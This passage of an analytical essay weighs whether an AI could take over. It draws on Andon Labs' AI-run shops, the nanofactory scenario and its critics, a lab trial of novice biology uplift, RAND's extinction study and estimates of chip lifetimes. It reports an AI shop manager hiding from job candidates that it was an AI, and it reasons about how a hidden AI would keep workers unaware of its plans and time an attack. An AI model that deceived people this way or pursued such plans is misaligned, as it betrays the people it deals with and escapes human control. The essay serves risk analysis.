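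In April 2026 Andon Labs went further and opened a shop in San Francisco under an AI manager called Luna. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, gave Luna $100,000 and a payment card, and told it to make a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed candidates by telephone and chose whom to hire. It also commissioned a mural and selected the stock. Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* reports that Luna didn't tell candidates it was an AI when it judged that doing so would hurt its chances of hiring them. Luna evidently had little trouble finding workers, and they did real work, such as opening the shop each morning and stocking its shelves.

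Managing them went worse. After four months the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Luna had approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop without staff and forced it to close. It posted one employee's salary where colleagues could see it, and it offered another an advance through a payment service where it had no account. One employee said she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things. Another called his supervisor "a damn near non-entity" in Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI*.

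In August Luna dismissed a worker for the first time, with a lot of human help. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It recommended dismissal only after staff at Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Humans then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. A reporter who visited in September found no customers and a business still losing money, according to the account Slashdot relayed.

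Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has had similar trouble. Its AI manager, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but the staff warned that the eggs would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' description of a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where the baristas show customers the strangest things Mona has bought.

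A proponent can fairly object that these are poor tests of a hostile AI. Luna's leniency may come from training that rewards agreeableness, and an AI with its own plans might be stricter. Luna also runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Hackenburg and colleagues used a larger model of the same generation, Claude Opus 4.6, to raise donations. The office shop went from steady losses to mostly profitable weeks within months, so AI managers may not stay this bad.

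Other features of the trials made Luna's job easier than it would be for an AI acting in secret. Andon Labs legally employs the workers, guarantees their pay and signed the lease. It also reads Luna's messages to them and steps in when something goes wrong. An AI acting in secret would need a human or a company to legally employ workers and sign leases, and could not expect a research team to remind it of its own policies.

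### Keeping people for years

Persuading someone once is very different from running an organisation whose members stay loyal, competent and discreet for years. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are strong evidence about one-off persuasion, at least for low-stakes choices and text conversations. The shops come closer to testing whether an AI can run an organisation, but they have involved only a handful of employees over several months, in businesses with nothing to hide. They provide no evidence about discretion, because nobody asked the workers to keep a secret and they have talked freely to journalists about their boss.

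A long conspiracy becomes more likely to be exposed with each person who understands the plan. Suppose each of them has a 1 per cent chance of giving it away in any year, independently of the others. Ten people would then have about a 74 per cent chance of keeping the secret for three years, and a hundred people would have only about a 5 per cent chance. The 1 per cent is invented, and people who trust each other or fear the same punishment do not act independently. Still, the difference shows why an AI would want most of its workers to be unaware of the plan.

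However, workers are less useful when they don't know the real purpose of their work. Mona's baristas could stop it from cooking the eggs because they knew they were working in a café and knew what its kitchen could do. A technician who believes a laboratory makes pesticides can fix a leaking pump, but will not notice that an experiment is failing at its real purpose. The AI would have to catch such failures itself through cameras, instruments and reports from people who don't know what matters. Or it could tell a few skilled people the truth and risk them telling others.

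The difficulty of recruiting people therefore depends a good deal on the plan. An AI doesn't need to recruit a company that already builds robots or data centres because it expects to sell them. Organising a secret factory with hundreds of workers who know its purpose seems beyond anything AI systems have shown they can do, and would be hard for people too. A plan that needs five specialists for six months falls between these in difficulty. If so small a group could make a weapon, an AI using that plan would avoid most of the problems that Fodor describes.

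## Could an AI develop a weapon that decides the outcome?

In the best-known story about an AI weapon, the AI needs only one human helper, who doesn't know who the work is for. The story comes from *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky's 2022 essay on why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. An AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order. It bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker, where they form a microscopic factory. The factory builds better machinery, which builds "diamondoid bacteria", tiny self-copying machines made of a diamond-like material. These live on sunlight and common elements in the air. They spread around the world on the wind and enter people's blood, and when a timer runs out, they kill everyone within the same second.

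Nobody could respond to such a weapon, so an AI that had it would have a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. An AI that only wanted to rule people could succeed with a much weaker weapon. It would have to disable or frighten the people who could stop the AI, preferably without wrecking the computers the AI runs on.

### What the nanofactory story assumes

Yudkowsky calls his story a lower bound, meaning that a very intelligent AI could do at least this much and would probably think of a better plan. He bases his confidence on earlier calculations of what nanotechnology (machinery built molecule by molecule) could physically do. He had been telling versions of the story for about a decade. In an older one, the AI uses its mail-order proteins to make an artificial ribosome (the part of a cell that builds proteins) and controls it with sound.

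Such calculations can show that a machine would work if it existed. They provide much less information about how to build the first one with a beaker and some proteins, and every stage of that part of the story depends on an assumption.

| Stage | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Design the proteins | The AI can predict how proteins that have never existed will fold, move and fit together |
| Order them | A company accepts the order, and its product matches the design |
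| Mix them | An untrained person can do it without spoiling the product, and the parts assemble themselves |
| Build better machinery | Machines made of protein can make machines out of a much harder material |
| Copy the "bacteria" | They find energy and raw material outdoors and copy themselves reliably |
| Spread and strike | They reach everybody, nobody detects them, and nearly all of them work |

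An engineer would expect to fail several times at each stage and learn from each failure. The AI's helper doesn't know what the beaker should contain, so the AI would have to run the research remotely, by asking for photographs or having samples sent to a testing company.

*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a critical review of the idea, drew on advice from Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham about experiments in mechanosynthesis, or building things by pushing molecules into place. The review started an argument about whether refuting the example matters. One reader imagined somebody who warns that a lone saboteur will sink a ship and, whenever anyone asks how, says he will blow up the boiler. If one man can't blow up the boiler, the reader thought, that is at least some evidence that the ship is safer than the warning suggested.

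That seems right, though how much evidence a bad plan provides depends on what else we know about the saboteur. If he had already sunk ten ships, one bad plan would hardly be reassuring. We have no such record for superintelligent AIs, so the argument depends more on examples, and a weak example weakens it more. Still, a weak nanotechnology example doesn't defeat the argument, since many takeover stories, including Karnofsky's, don't need nanotechnology.

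### How long do inventions take?

Fodor doubts that an AI could build new weapons soon after designing them. Building them requires precision factories, specific materials, many rounds of testing, and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that experienced workers have but nobody has written down. He points out that Lockheed Martin's F-35 fighter took about 15 years to go from the first design to production at scale, and that the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. He thinks even a very capable AI would need years to build a working nanofactory, and that hiding the work would make it harder.

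*Contra EY*, a blogger's reply to Yudkowsky from the same year, makes a similar case with a longer list of inventions. It separates those that built on decades of earlier work from those that had little to build on.

| Technology | Earlier work to build on | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna's COVID vaccine | Much | 45 days | From the virus's genetic sequence to the first batch |
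| Apollo 8 | Much | 134 days | From proposing a trip to the Moon to making it |
| P-80 jet fighter | Much | 143 days | Design and construction |
| Nuclear submarine Nautilus | Much | 3.2 years | Work up to the launch |
| Aeroplane | Little | 27 years | From the Wright brothers' first work to mass production |
| mRNA vaccines | Little | 36 years | From the first synthesis to mass production |
| Atomic bomb | Little | 40 years | From Einstein's paper on relativity to Hiroshima |
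| Submarine | Little | 63 years | From the first working craft to the first sinking of a warship |

A nanofactory belongs with the inventions that had little to build on. The blogger concludes that an AI would need 30 years or more to develop something so new, however intelligent it was, because it would have to rely on people for physical work until its own machinery existed.

The long times in this list are weaker evidence than they seem, because they count calendar years rather than years of work. Nobody spent 63 years steadily improving the submarine. Einstein's paper was not about weapons, and physicists discovered nuclear fission only at the end of 1938, less than seven years before the first bomb. The figure for aeroplanes seems too long, since the armies of the First World War were already using tens of thousands of them about 15 years after the Wrights' first flight.

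With these corrections, 30 years no longer looks like a minimum. But the atomic bomb still took several years, and the American project that built it had more than 100,000 workers and the support of a government at war, neither of which an AI in hiding would have.

Fodor's examples have a similar weakness. Lockheed took 15 years to bring the F-35 to production at scale, but it designed and built the first P-80 in 143 days. The F-35 is far more complicated, and building a first aircraft takes less time than reaching production at scale. But some of the difference comes from peacetime politics and budgets, and an AI in a hurry would not have to accept those delays.

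Moderna's vaccine supports Fodor's argument better than his own examples do. The company needed 45 days to make a first batch and then most of 2020 to find out whether the vaccine worked. A weapon designer could skip the tests that protect patients but, as Fodor points out, would still want to know that the weapon works before using it, since a failed attack would reveal what the AI is trying to do.

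### Can thinking replace experiments?

Yudkowsky answers that a mind much more intelligent than ours could learn from less evidence than we need. Suppose, for example, that there are 1,024 possible designs for a device, only one of them works, and each test takes three weeks. A researcher who tries the designs one at a time will need about 512 tests on average, which take nearly 30 years. A better researcher might find tests that each rule out half of the remaining designs, and would then need only ten tests, which take 30 weeks.

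However intelligent an AI is, it needs at least ten tests if each gives only a yes or a no, because one such answer cannot be relied on to rule out more than half the list. An AI with enough money could run all 1,024 original tests at once and finish in three weeks. But it would need 1,024 sets of equipment and people to look after them, and suppliers would notice the orders.

The numbers are invented. The example favors the AI by assuming that researchers have a complete list of possible designs, which they don't in a new field, and that no test fails because of a mistake such as a dropped sample. It is also too strict in treating each result as a single yes or no, since a good instrument returns thousands of measurements. The number of experiments an AI would need therefore depends heavily on its instruments. Fodor similarly says that many sciences are limited more by a shortage of good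 data than by a shortage of clever people.

He also notes that researchers publish over a hundred times as many papers a year as they did about seventy years ago, yet progress has not obviously sped up. *Contra EY* cites a study of computer chips by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Chip density kept growing at a steady rate after 1971, but research effort had to rise 18-fold to sustain that growth, so each researcher achieved less.

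This is good evidence that progress gets harder. It is weaker evidence that extra thinking is useless, because the chipmakers kept up their pace by adding researchers. If an AI suddenly multiplied the research effort in some field by a thousand, the chip figures suggest that progress would speed up for a while, then run into diminishing returns.

A reader of Fodor's essay argued that experience curves support the same conclusion. In many industries, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If it falls by 20 per cent per doubling, ten doublings reduce it to about 11 per cent of its starting level (0.8 to the tenth power). So effort does reduce costs, and fairly predictably. But ten doublings mean raising total production about a thousandfold, which a company can't do just by thinking. The curves therefore support Fodor's point about learning by doing at least as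 well as they support his critic's argument.

The same reader noted that AIs would exchange ideas much faster than people, so ideas that took human science decades to develop might take them far less time. This argument is most convincing for mathematics and theory, and matters less in fields where progress has to wait for experiments.

### What AlphaFold proves

Yudkowsky can point to one real case of an AI doing what people thought would need experiments. Biologists had struggled for decades to predict the complicated shapes that protein chains fold into, and critics used to ask him how even a superintelligence could do it. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a system from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, predicted these shapes far more accurately than any earlier program.

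*Contra EY* replied that AlphaFold gave only one stable shape for each protein, though real proteins change shape, and could not handle groups of proteins or the metals and other molecules attached to them. About two years later, part of this objection became outdated when AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, could predict many of these combinations. Critics who base their case on what a particular program can't do yet will probably have to keep revising it.

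A more lasting objection is that AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures, which laboratories had worked out through half a century of difficult experiments. There are no such examples to learn from for diamond-like machines that copy themselves. AlphaFold shows that AI can replace many further experiments in a field where people have already done a great number, but it is little evidence of what AI can do in a field where they have done none.

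An AI might avoid the lack of data by simulating the physical world. Yudkowsky often cites AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, which learned the board game Go in about a day by playing against itself. As Fodor says, this worked because the rules of Go are simple and completely known, so every practice game was a real game. An AI scientist practising in a simulation would learn how the simulation behaves, which may differ from how the world behaves. A simulation that closely matches the world requires someone to measure the world first, and the AI needs enough computing power to run it.

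### A laboratory trial with beginners

A familiar kind of weapon may be a greater danger than a new one. Biologists already know how to grow viruses, and an AI might help someone without their training to do it. Language models score higher than many experts on written questions about laboratory work, which has worried governments and AI companies, but those scores may not carry over to a real laboratory.

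Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants came to a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day. The researchers gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and the best AI models of the time, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the experiments.

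The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that model part of the process of making a virus: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus of a kind that doctors use in gene therapy.

| Share of participants who succeeded | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three tasks: researchers' assumption beforehand | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| All three tasks: forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
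| All three tasks: result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells: result | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells: only people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, though the difference is well within what chance would produce. Its members did better at growing cells and succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further overall, with a higher completion rate in 21 of the 22 steps into which the researchers divided the tasks.

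Because so few people finished, the team also fitted a statistical model to the results from all the tasks together. They estimated that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI most likely helped modestly, but it may have made people somewhat less successful or more than doubled their success. For the three main tasks, the top of the corresponding range is 2.35. Since 6.6 per cent of beginners succeeded at those tasks without AI, even multiplying their success rate by 2.35 would leave about 84 per cent failing.

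The models gave the AI group usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, errors that a beginner cannot recognise. The AI group lost confidence in the models over the weeks, while the other group grew more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

Tacit knowledge was a bigger obstacle for some tasks than for others. The researchers expected growing cells to be difficult, because people usually learn to keep cells clean and judge their health by working beside someone experienced. More than half of the internet group managed it anyway. Some of what people call tacit knowledge is probably already on video.

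The trial can't rule out a fairly large effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the three tasks, a study with so few successes would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and didn't ask participants to combine the tasks into one continuous process. They warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

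Those omissions make real projects harder than the trial, but other differences would help a hostile AI. It could look for trained technicians instead of taking whoever answered an advertisement, and it would not have to wait for a beginner to think of the right question. Hong and colleagues mention recent work in which AI systems sped up trained researchers. They also note that newer AI tools built for biology make fewer of the errors that held up the DNA task, and that tools for automating laboratory work might change the result again.

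An automated laboratory, where robots carry out experiments that a computer has planned, would remove the need for clumsy human lab work. An AI that controlled one could repeat experiments through the night, and it would need fewer people who might reveal the plan. It would still have to wait for cells to grow. Unless it owned the laboratory, it would also have to send its experiments to a company that could inspect them.

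The trial is therefore good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 could not turn an ordinary person into a virologist within two months. It does not show what later models could do with an experienced team, which an AI planning a takeover would surely try to find.

### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

An AI might not need to develop a weapon, because nuclear weapons already exist. *Contra EY* considers an AI that doesn't care about its own survival and tricks a government into launching a nuclear strike. It argues that people could already start a nuclear war without AI, so AI would at worst make one somewhat more likely. But such disasters haven't happened partly because few people capable of causing them want to. An AI that did want one, and worked at it patiently, would remove some of that protection even if it invented nothing.

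In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), the RAND researchers Michael Vermeer, Lathrop (an engineer) and Alvin Moon (a mathematician) started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. Vermeer explained in Scientific American that a collapse of civilisation that left survivors would not count. They chose three familiar dangers and worked out what it would take for each to cause extinction.

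The RAND team considered several ways an AI might bring about a nuclear war. A government could give the AI a part in launch decisions, or the AI could deceive officials with false messages or false technical data, or break into weapons systems whose safeguards had weakened. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's conclusion that there was "no plausible way" for any of this to cause extinction. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads in total. According to Vermeer, exploding all of them would probably put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and they could not contaminate all the world's farmland.

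The team was less sure about engineered diseases. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. He believes an attack using more than one disease could come closer to killing everyone it reached. But some communities would cut themselves off, and the AI would need capable robots or human helpers to find them while the power stations and data centres it relied on were shutting down. The team could not say whether extinction was likely in this scenario, but would not rule it out.

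The scenario that came closest to refuting the hypothesis, and the one people discuss least, involves industrial gases that warm the planet far more powerfully than carbon dioxide does and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the mass of plastic that people make in a year, would leave nowhere on Earth for humans to live. The Sociable quotes the report's description of this as "a true extinction threat" and its admission that the authors could not see what an AI would add.

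An AI probably couldn't do this in secret. Because the gases last so long, it could produce them more slowly over many years, but that would also give inspectors longer to notice. Measurements of the atmosphere would also reveal the gas. An AI that could run such an industry without interference would already have most of what a takeover is supposed to achieve.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to carry out any of these plans, and would fail if it lacked even one: the goal of killing everyone, control over physical systems such as chemical plants, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and the ability to keep working without human maintenance. The team also accepts that a capable enemy would probably combine several methods, and that survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next disaster, so its separate verdicts on each method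 may understate the danger.

In September 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* quoted Vermeer calling forecasts of AI extinction "prophecies" that depend on untestable assumptions. The column adds that his team thought people probably should rule extinction out, which is a stronger claim than the team's published verdicts on disease and on greenhouse gases. Vermeer's objection also applies to predictions that humanity would survive, since nobody can test how well the last few thousand people would hide.

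### Rotterdam

The Existential Risk Observatory uses the bombing of Rotterdam to show how much less an AI needs for control than for extinction. In May 1940 German aircraft bombed the city, killing about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands surrendered. The dead were about 0.013 per cent of the country's nine million inhabitants, whereas a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still fail RAND's test for extinction. Conquerors rarely kill everybody, because most people stop resisting once they are shown that resistance is hopeless.

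The Observatory says that RAND rated both deceiving the people who command nuclear weapons and seizing the weapons as serious risks. RAND set these scenarios aside mainly because a nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. That doesn't rule out a takeover, because an AI could govern the survivors.

An AI seeking control would need only two of RAND's four conditions, control over some physical systems and help from people, because the people it ruled could maintain its machines. Control over physical systems may become easier to get. A separate RAND paper on robotics raises the possibility that a single software update could make millions of robots serve a hostile AI.

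But the comparison with Rotterdam leaves out the German army. German troops had been fighting in the Netherlands for four days when the bombs fell, and they then occupied the country and governed it with the help of Dutch officials. The figure of 0.013 per cent covers only deaths from the bombing and does not measure how many soldiers Germany needed. An AI with a terrible weapon and no soldiers could destroy a city, but it could not make people in the next city go to work. It would need human followers or robots to enforce its orders.

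The Dutch could also expect that most of them would survive the occupation. People who think an enemy means to kill them all have much less reason to surrender, so an AI would have to make a believable promise to spare them. It would also have to reveal that it was making demands, and people would then try to switch it off. Nuclear weapons would be especially awkward for the AI to use, since they would destroy power grids and data centres along with the cities.

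People could lose control to AI without any weapon. Moon, who co-wrote the extinction report, has since worked with the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux on a model of how people might slowly give up the power to make their own decisions. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says there may be no dramatic moment when AI takes over.

### Weapons nobody has thought of

The Observatory also complains that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. RAND's researchers had tried to predict the plans of something far more intelligent than themselves, and a study of three known dangers cannot rule out others. *Extinction of the human species*, a review in an academic journal, also says that new technology will probably make more devastating weapons possible.

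One reader of the Observatory's reply answered that even a very intelligent AI has a limited set of tools, and asked for at least one concrete alternative. The request is reasonable, but the lack of an answer doesn't prove much, since people in 1900 could not have described an atomic bomb. Somebody would still have to build an unknown weapon, which would require materials, equipment and enough testing to give the AI some confidence that it worked. Fodor's objection therefore also applies to weapons that RAND's list leaves out, although it only gives reason to expect trouble and delay, and doesn't show that such weapons are impossible.

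RAND's conclusion about nuclear weapons is the most secure one here, because it depends on the number of warheads and the size of the planet, which would be the same for a more intelligent AI. The conclusion about disease is much less secure, and the trial with beginners does little to settle it. The history of invention and the case of AlphaFold both make it very unlikely that an AI could go from a beaker to a working nanofactory in a few days, but they don't support a minimum of 30 years either. New weapons seem more likely to take months or years of testing, and whether the AI would have that long depends on who is monitoring it.

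The delay would be shortest for an AI that a government had put to work in its own weapons laboratories, with trained staff, instruments and permission to run tests. It would hardly need the beaker in Yudkowsky's scenario. But a weapon that killed a large part of the population would also kill many of the people who keep the AI's electricity on and replace its broken machines.

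## Could AI systems keep running if people stopped maintaining them?

An AI depends on technicians to replace broken parts in its data centre. It also depends on many people who work elsewhere, including the crews that repair power lines, the engineers who tune machines in Taiwanese chip factories, and the miners who dig up the quartz that becomes silicon. An AI that killed these people, or made their work impossible, would have to do their jobs itself or eventually stop running.

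### From the power station to the quartz mine

Some of these jobs matter within minutes and others only after years. The times below are rough judgements, since nobody has tried the experiment.

| What the AI needs | What people do now | How long it might manage without them |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Deliver fuel, balance the grid, repair lines | Days or weeks; longer with its own solar panels |
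| Cooling | Repair pumps and fans, clean filters | Months, but only minutes once the cooling stops |
| Spare parts | Make and fit power supplies, cables and drives | Months; longer if it strips broken machines |
| New chips | Make, test and ship them | Years |
| Chip-making machines and raw materials | Build and repair the machines, mine and refine quartz | Until it needs new chips |

Electricity is the most urgent need. A grid has to match supply to demand from moment to moment, and most power stations need staff and fuel. A data centre's backup diesel generators usually have enough fuel for a day or two. How long a grid would last without people depends on the season and the type of power station, but an AI could hardly count on more than a few weeks.

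Chips are the hardest thing to replace. Making them requires mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers and printing circuits on the wafers with lithography machines, which use light to draw microscopic patterns. The Dutch company ASML makes all the most advanced of these machines. AI Impacts notes that each stage has only a few important firms, scattered around the world. Engineers at these firms pass on much of their knowledge through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found that knowledge difficult to copy.

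Chip factories also need steady power, and power companies need electronic parts to supply it. An AI that let one industry collapse while it learned to run the other might lose both.

### Would killing everyone be suicide?

An AI Impacts post responds to Yudkowsky's scenario in which everybody falls over dead within the same second. It argues that both sides can lose a conflict, and that if everyone died tomorrow, the AI would soon stop running too. The post also answers four objections to this argument.

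One reply is that the AI could work out how to do every job itself. AI Impacts agrees that it might, but the AI would be depending for its survival on skills it had never used. Robots with hands as good as ours would not remove this risk, because most people couldn't repair a lithography machine either.

An AI could practise making chips and running its own grid before it had to do so without people. If it practised in secret, people would notice much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. But a company that pays an AI to automate its chip factory is paying for that practice, and has no reason to be alarmed by it.

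The AI could instead enslave or persuade skilled workers until it had learned their skills. AI Impacts replies that it would need all the relevant people, in many countries and with many outlooks, which is much harder than winning over a small, chosen group. This is the weakest of the four answers. It explains why a conspiracy would be difficult, but an AI that had already taken over would not need power workers to be loyal. Most of them would probably keep going to work because their own families need electricity too.

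The last objection is that the AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts points out that takeover scenarios usually assume an AI with long-term goals, which it can't pursue once it has stopped running. An AI without such goals would also have less reason to seize power in the first place. AI Impacts concedes that the possibility remains, since some people do kill others and then themselves.

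Readers of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* raised other difficulties. One argued that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would surely have secured its independence already. But an AI might be able to kill everyone before it could survive alone. A few specialists, for example, might make a terrible disease but could not run a chip industry. Another reader suggested that the AI might find a much simpler way to make chips, or own enough automated industry to have years to learn the rest. The same reader expected a greedy AI's quickest route to independence to involve keeping some humans around, possibly for generations.

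If that is right, the suicide argument is mostly about timing, since it only gives an AI a reason to wait before killing people.

The argument also doesn't help against an AI that miscalculates. One reader imagined an outcome more like a nuclear meltdown than a nuclear war, in which a fairly stupid system plays the part of a villain and seizes much of the world's computing power, communications and electricity, and civilisation falls apart. When the system later needs a repair, it calls the right people, but nobody answers.

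### How long do the chips last?

AI Impacts puts the life of a GPU at about five to seven years, but some commentators put it much lower. Goedecke's blog post *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces the popular figure of "three years at most" to an anonymous Google architect, whom a research firm had apparently paid for an interview.

The companies that own the chips say they last longer. Google has claimed to run eight-year-old chips of its own design at full load, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, a 2020 chip. Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation* reports that Microsoft's cloud service kept several older kinds of GPU for seven to nine years. All these companies benefit when people believe that chips last, and Ornn earns its money in the chip rental market.

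The best public records of GPU failures come from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Min, Hong and colleagues analysed 19,319 of its GPUs, all installed before 2016, in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023). Over nearly seven years, about 22 per cent failed: 3,093 had memory errors and 1,127 lost their connection to the rest of the computer. The true rate was probably higher, because some GPUs left service before they could fail.

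Cooling made a large difference. *SSH-Net* (2026), a newer analysis of the same records, found that GPUs in the top section of each cabinet failed sooner than those at the bottom, where the cold air came in. According to Goedecke, more than 95 per cent of the GPUs in the bottom section lasted three years. After six years, more than 90 per cent had survived in the best positions there, and more than 60 per cent in the worst.

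Modern chips run hotter and may wear out faster. In *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025), the data scientist David Bader estimates that about 9 per cent of GPUs fail each year, compared with 5 per cent of ordinary processors. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) used two and a half years of error records from a system with newer Nvidia chips, including the A100 and H100. It estimated that a large system would need 5 to 20 per cent more machines than its work requires, to cover for those out of action. Many such faults are temporary, but somebody or something has to restart the machine or replace the part.

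Much of the public argument about chip life is about money. Fortune (2025) reported the investor Michael Burry's charge that technology companies spread the cost of their chips over too many years, understating it by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a working chip becomes worthless once its electricity and cooling cost more than its output sells for. An AI with no competitors would have no reason to throw such a chip away unless it was short of electricity. So five to seven years is a fair estimate of how long a company keeps a GPU, but many chips would work for longer.

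### A fleet without replacements

Suppose an AI has a million chips and can't get any more. If a fixed share *f* of them fails each year, the number left after *t* years is 1,000,000 × (1 − *f*)^*t*. Titan's losses of 22 per cent in seven years equal about 3.5 per cent a year. The table compares that rate with Bader's and with a hypothetical 20 per cent for an AI that can't keep its machines cool.

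| Share failing each year | Left after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 837,000 | 700,000 | 490,000 | 19 years |
| 9% | 624,000 | 389,000 | 152,000 | 7 years |
| 20% | 328,000 | 107,000 | 12,000 | 3 years |

Real failures are less regular. Many of Titan's failures came at around three and a half years, and memory errors peaked again later. But even on Bader's figure, more than a third of an AI's chips would still work after a decade.

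An AI could also make better use of the chips it has. If 9 per cent of them were lost each year, it could keep the number of copies the same by fitting 10 per cent more copies onto each chip every year. Cotra expects an AI population to begin by turning itself into smaller models and more efficient code, until it runs out of improvements and has to build hardware.

An AI would therefore have years to find a solution to chips wearing out, but not to the grid failing. The calculation assumes that the electricity stays on and that something replaces the pumps and power supplies. AI Impacts' argument would be almost as strong without its figure for GPUs.

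### What Cotra means by self-sufficient

In January 2026 Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a clearer milestone than artificial general intelligence, which people define in too many ways. AIs would meet it if they could keep copying themselves indefinitely without people, starting with chips, power stations, factories and robots that already exist. AIs clever enough to run power stations would not meet it if people still did the work, though Cotra allows that they might improvise a way to manage without people.

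To copy themselves indefinitely, the AIs would have to do much more than make repairs. They would have to open new mines, find substitutes for materials that ran short, cope with their own pollution, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. Cotra thinks they would also need to discover new science.

She thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten, partly because she expects the AI industry to automate itself quickly. The industry sells little directly to consumers, faces comparatively light regulation and adopts new technology readily. AI companies are already trying to automate their own research, and she guesses that chip designers are doing the same. If a supplier is slow, an AI company can try to take over that part of the business. By the time AIs can do every job, earlier systems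 will already be doing many of them, so installing the latest ones should be quick. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would add more than a couple of years, though she calls this an open research problem.

Her description fits chip design very well and a chip factory fairly well. It fits power stations and mines much less well, since they need permits and often belong to old, cautious companies. Even after buying a mine, the new owner would still have to learn how to run it without miners.

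In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes stages of automation. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines could produce at least some output without any people. No major industry has reached this stage, and even the best combine harvester needs a farmer. An industry reaches "parity" when losing the AIs would slow it more than losing the people would. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives Cotra's median date for parity in AI production, from mines to data centres, as mid-2032. Its author's median is late 2034 for a similar milestone that also includes the ability to win wars.

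Even if AI systems could make working replacement chips, their numbers might still shrink. If robots could make only 10,000 chips a year and 9 per cent of all chips failed each year, a fleet of one million chips would shrink by nearly 90 per cent. It would level off at about 111,000 chips (10,000 divided by 0.09), when yearly failures matched production. The remaining systems could keep running, though, and might learn to make chips faster.

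Cotra expects AIs to automate AI research first, which should produce systems that learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. She writes that the remaining work is then mainly installing them in enough places and building enough machines for them to operate. Nearly all of Lee's objections are about this last stage.

### The debate with Lee

Cotra and Lee differ by about forty years on when self-sufficient AI will arrive. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving within twenty years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of never arriving. His median estimate is fifty years.

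He bases this on robots he has written about. Six years earlier, he had visited a university where Starship's small wheeled robots delivered lunch at four miles an hour. They worked, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but most streets still have no delivery robots. He can't say exactly why, but suspects a mix of engineering work, repairs and thin profits. Waymo's driverless cars could handle 99 per cent of situations about ten years ago, but the rest took far longer than people expected.

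Lee worries about robots' durability as much as their skill. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals from small injuries like a cut finger. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor would make the maintenance problem worse, because somebody has to maintain it too.

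Cotra thinks robots mainly lack good enough AI. Companies already build thousands of humanoid robots, and if better AI could make them useful, the question would be how many the AIs need. She also mentions a route without humanoid robots, in which very intelligent systems direct laboratory research and create tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that enough clever AIs would probably find a way, but thinks it might take decades. The doubts about Yudkowsky's nanofactory also apply to the route that uses tiny machines.

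The delivery robots are a good reason to doubt forecasts that assume a working prototype will quickly change the world. They are weaker evidence about chips, because no one urgently needed slightly cheaper lunch delivery.

### What the engineers know

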